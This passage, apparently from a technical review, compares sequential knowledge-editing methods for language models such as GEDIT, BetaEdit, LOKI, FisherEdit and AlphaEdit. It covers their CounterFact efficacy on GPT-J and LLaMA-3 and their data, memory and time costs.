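To choose μ, GEDIT computes a number q for each new key, which is large if the key lies mostly in little-used directions. It then sets μ = q/c, where c is the desired editability. For a single fact, the editor therefore writes the same fraction of the residual, c/(1 + c), whatever the key. Suppose two keys have q values of 30,000 and 3,000. With μ fixed at 15,000, the editor would write 67% of the first fact's residual and 17% of the second's. With c = 2, GEDIT lowers μ to 1,500 for the second key and writes 67% of both.

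GEDIT's rule avoids assuming that one ridge strength, μ, suits every fact and model. Liu and colleagues found that with μ fixed at 15,000, too many edits to LLaMA-3 failed, while edits to GPT-J did too much damage to neighbouring facts. The rule applies to one fact at a time, and the paper gives no guarantee for batches, where a single μ has to serve keys that differ and may conflict. GEDIT also still depends on Wikipedia text to identify which directions matter.

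After 10,000 single CounterFact edits with GEDIT, LLaMA-3 gave the new answer for 64.7% of paraphrases, while the rate with AlphaEdit and history-aware MEMIT had fallen to zero. BetaEdit reached 57.4% in its own paper under similar conditions. The GEDIT paper's main comparison doesn't include BetaEdit, so it's unclear whether GEDIT or BetaEdit keeps working for more edits.

GEDIT's results also illustrate the capacity argument. When 85% of the energy is kept, the projector leaves between about 5,200 and 8,300 directions in LLaMA-3. That is too few to protect 10,000 independent edited keys exactly, so the method must rely on the soft penalty for earlier edits. Most of those edits still survive. The drawback is that the energy threshold must be chosen carefully. On GPT-J, keeping 90% of the energy gave an efficacy about 10 points higher than keeping either 85% or 95%.

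One measurement in the paper conflicts with the reasoning behind BetaEdit. Liu and colleagues tracked leakage, the total change in preserved values, over 10,000 edits. In some phases, GEDIT leaked more than history-aware MEMIT but still preserved neighbouring facts better, which they attribute to GEDIT's complete protection of the strongest directions. If they are right, which directions leak matters more than the total amount of leakage, so the total is a poor target.

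### How RECT, PRUNE and SPHERE do with history protection

RECT and PRUNE had no protection for earlier edits in the BetaEdit comparison. For the GEDIT paper, Liu and colleagues ran both, along with SPHERE, on top of history-aware MEMIT. The authors developed none of the three, although they did have their own method to promote. These are CounterFact results after 10,000 edits, averaged over three orders of the edits:

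| Method | GPT-J efficacy, one fact at a time | GPT-J efficacy, batches of 20 | LLaMA-3 generalization, one fact at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-aware MEMIT alone | 26.7 | 82.4 | 0 |
| With RECT | 30.2 | 80.2 | 0 |
| With PRUNE | 28.5 | 81.5 | 0 |
| With SPHERE | 37.6 | 78.4 | 25.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 83.7 | 83.5 | 0 |

RECT and PRUNE added less than 4 points on GPT-J and didn't stop LLaMA-3 from failing. Trimming or compressing an update afterwards therefore seems to extend the limit very little once the editor protects earlier edits. SPHERE, which removes the update's effect along W's strongest directions, extended it further. Batch size mattered more than any of these three methods. Writing 20 facts at a time instead of one roughly tripled history-aware MEMIT's efficacy on GPT-J, without any new constraint.

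Most evidence for the newer repairs comes from their own developers. The papers on BetaEdit, LOKI, FisherEdit and GEDIT don't include one another's methods in their main comparisons. They all include AlphaEdit, but its score varies too much between experiments to serve as a common baseline for ranking the other four.

### Data, memory and time

The repairs differ more clearly in what they need than in how well they have done so far:

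| Method | Data for preservation | What the editor keeps between edits | Main recurring computation | Longest series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaEdit | Wikipedia keys | Projector and sums over keys | Large decomposition every 1,000 edits | 10,000 |
| EvoEdit | Wikipedia keys | Directions removed so far | Small decomposition per batch | 10,000 |
| LOKI | None | Nothing | Decomposition of each chosen weight matrix per edit | 1,000 |
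| FisherEdit | 1,000 MMLU questions | Importance values and all edited keys | One solution per row of W | About 1,000 |
| GEDIT | Wikipedia keys | Remaining directions and sums over keys | Inverse of a smaller matrix | 10,000 |

A full projector for LLaMA-3 has about 206 million entries per layer, or 0.8 gigabytes at 32 bits each. FisherEdit's importance values have the same shape as W and take up less than a third of that space. Peak memory in the FisherEdit paper was still about 35 gigabytes for both FisherEdit and AlphaEdit, because the model itself uses most of it.

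FisherEdit saves much more time in preparation. Yang and colleagues needed 17.7 minutes to compute F, compared with 10.8 hours for AlphaEdit's statistics. Including preparation, 1,000 edits took 53 minutes with FisherEdit and more than 11 hours with AlphaEdit. Using only 50 MMLU questions lowered FisherEdit's average score by less than a point, so preparation could be even shorter.

Eskandar and colleagues report an even longer preparation time for AlphaEdit, 56 hours on an A100, but this covers all 32 layers of LLaMA-3, and AlphaEdit edits only five. Judging by the times they list for individual layers, those five would take about five hours.

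Preparation also matters less as the number of edits grows, because it is done only once per model. Excluding preparation, LOKI took 17.6 seconds per edit on an H200 graphics card and AlphaEdit took 20.2. When Eskandar and colleagues spread the preparation time for five layers over 600 edits, AlphaEdit took nearly twice as long per edit as LOKI. Over 10,000 edits, the same preparation would add less than a second to each.

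The time per edit therefore matters most in long series of edits. GEDIT took about 12 hours to make 10,000 single edits to LLaMA-3 on one A6000 card, or 4.3 seconds per edit, and was substantially faster than AlphaEdit in the same test. Its stronger projector contributes to this speed by leaving a smaller matrix to invert. At 85% of the energy, the inversion needs roughly 5 to 20 times fewer operations.
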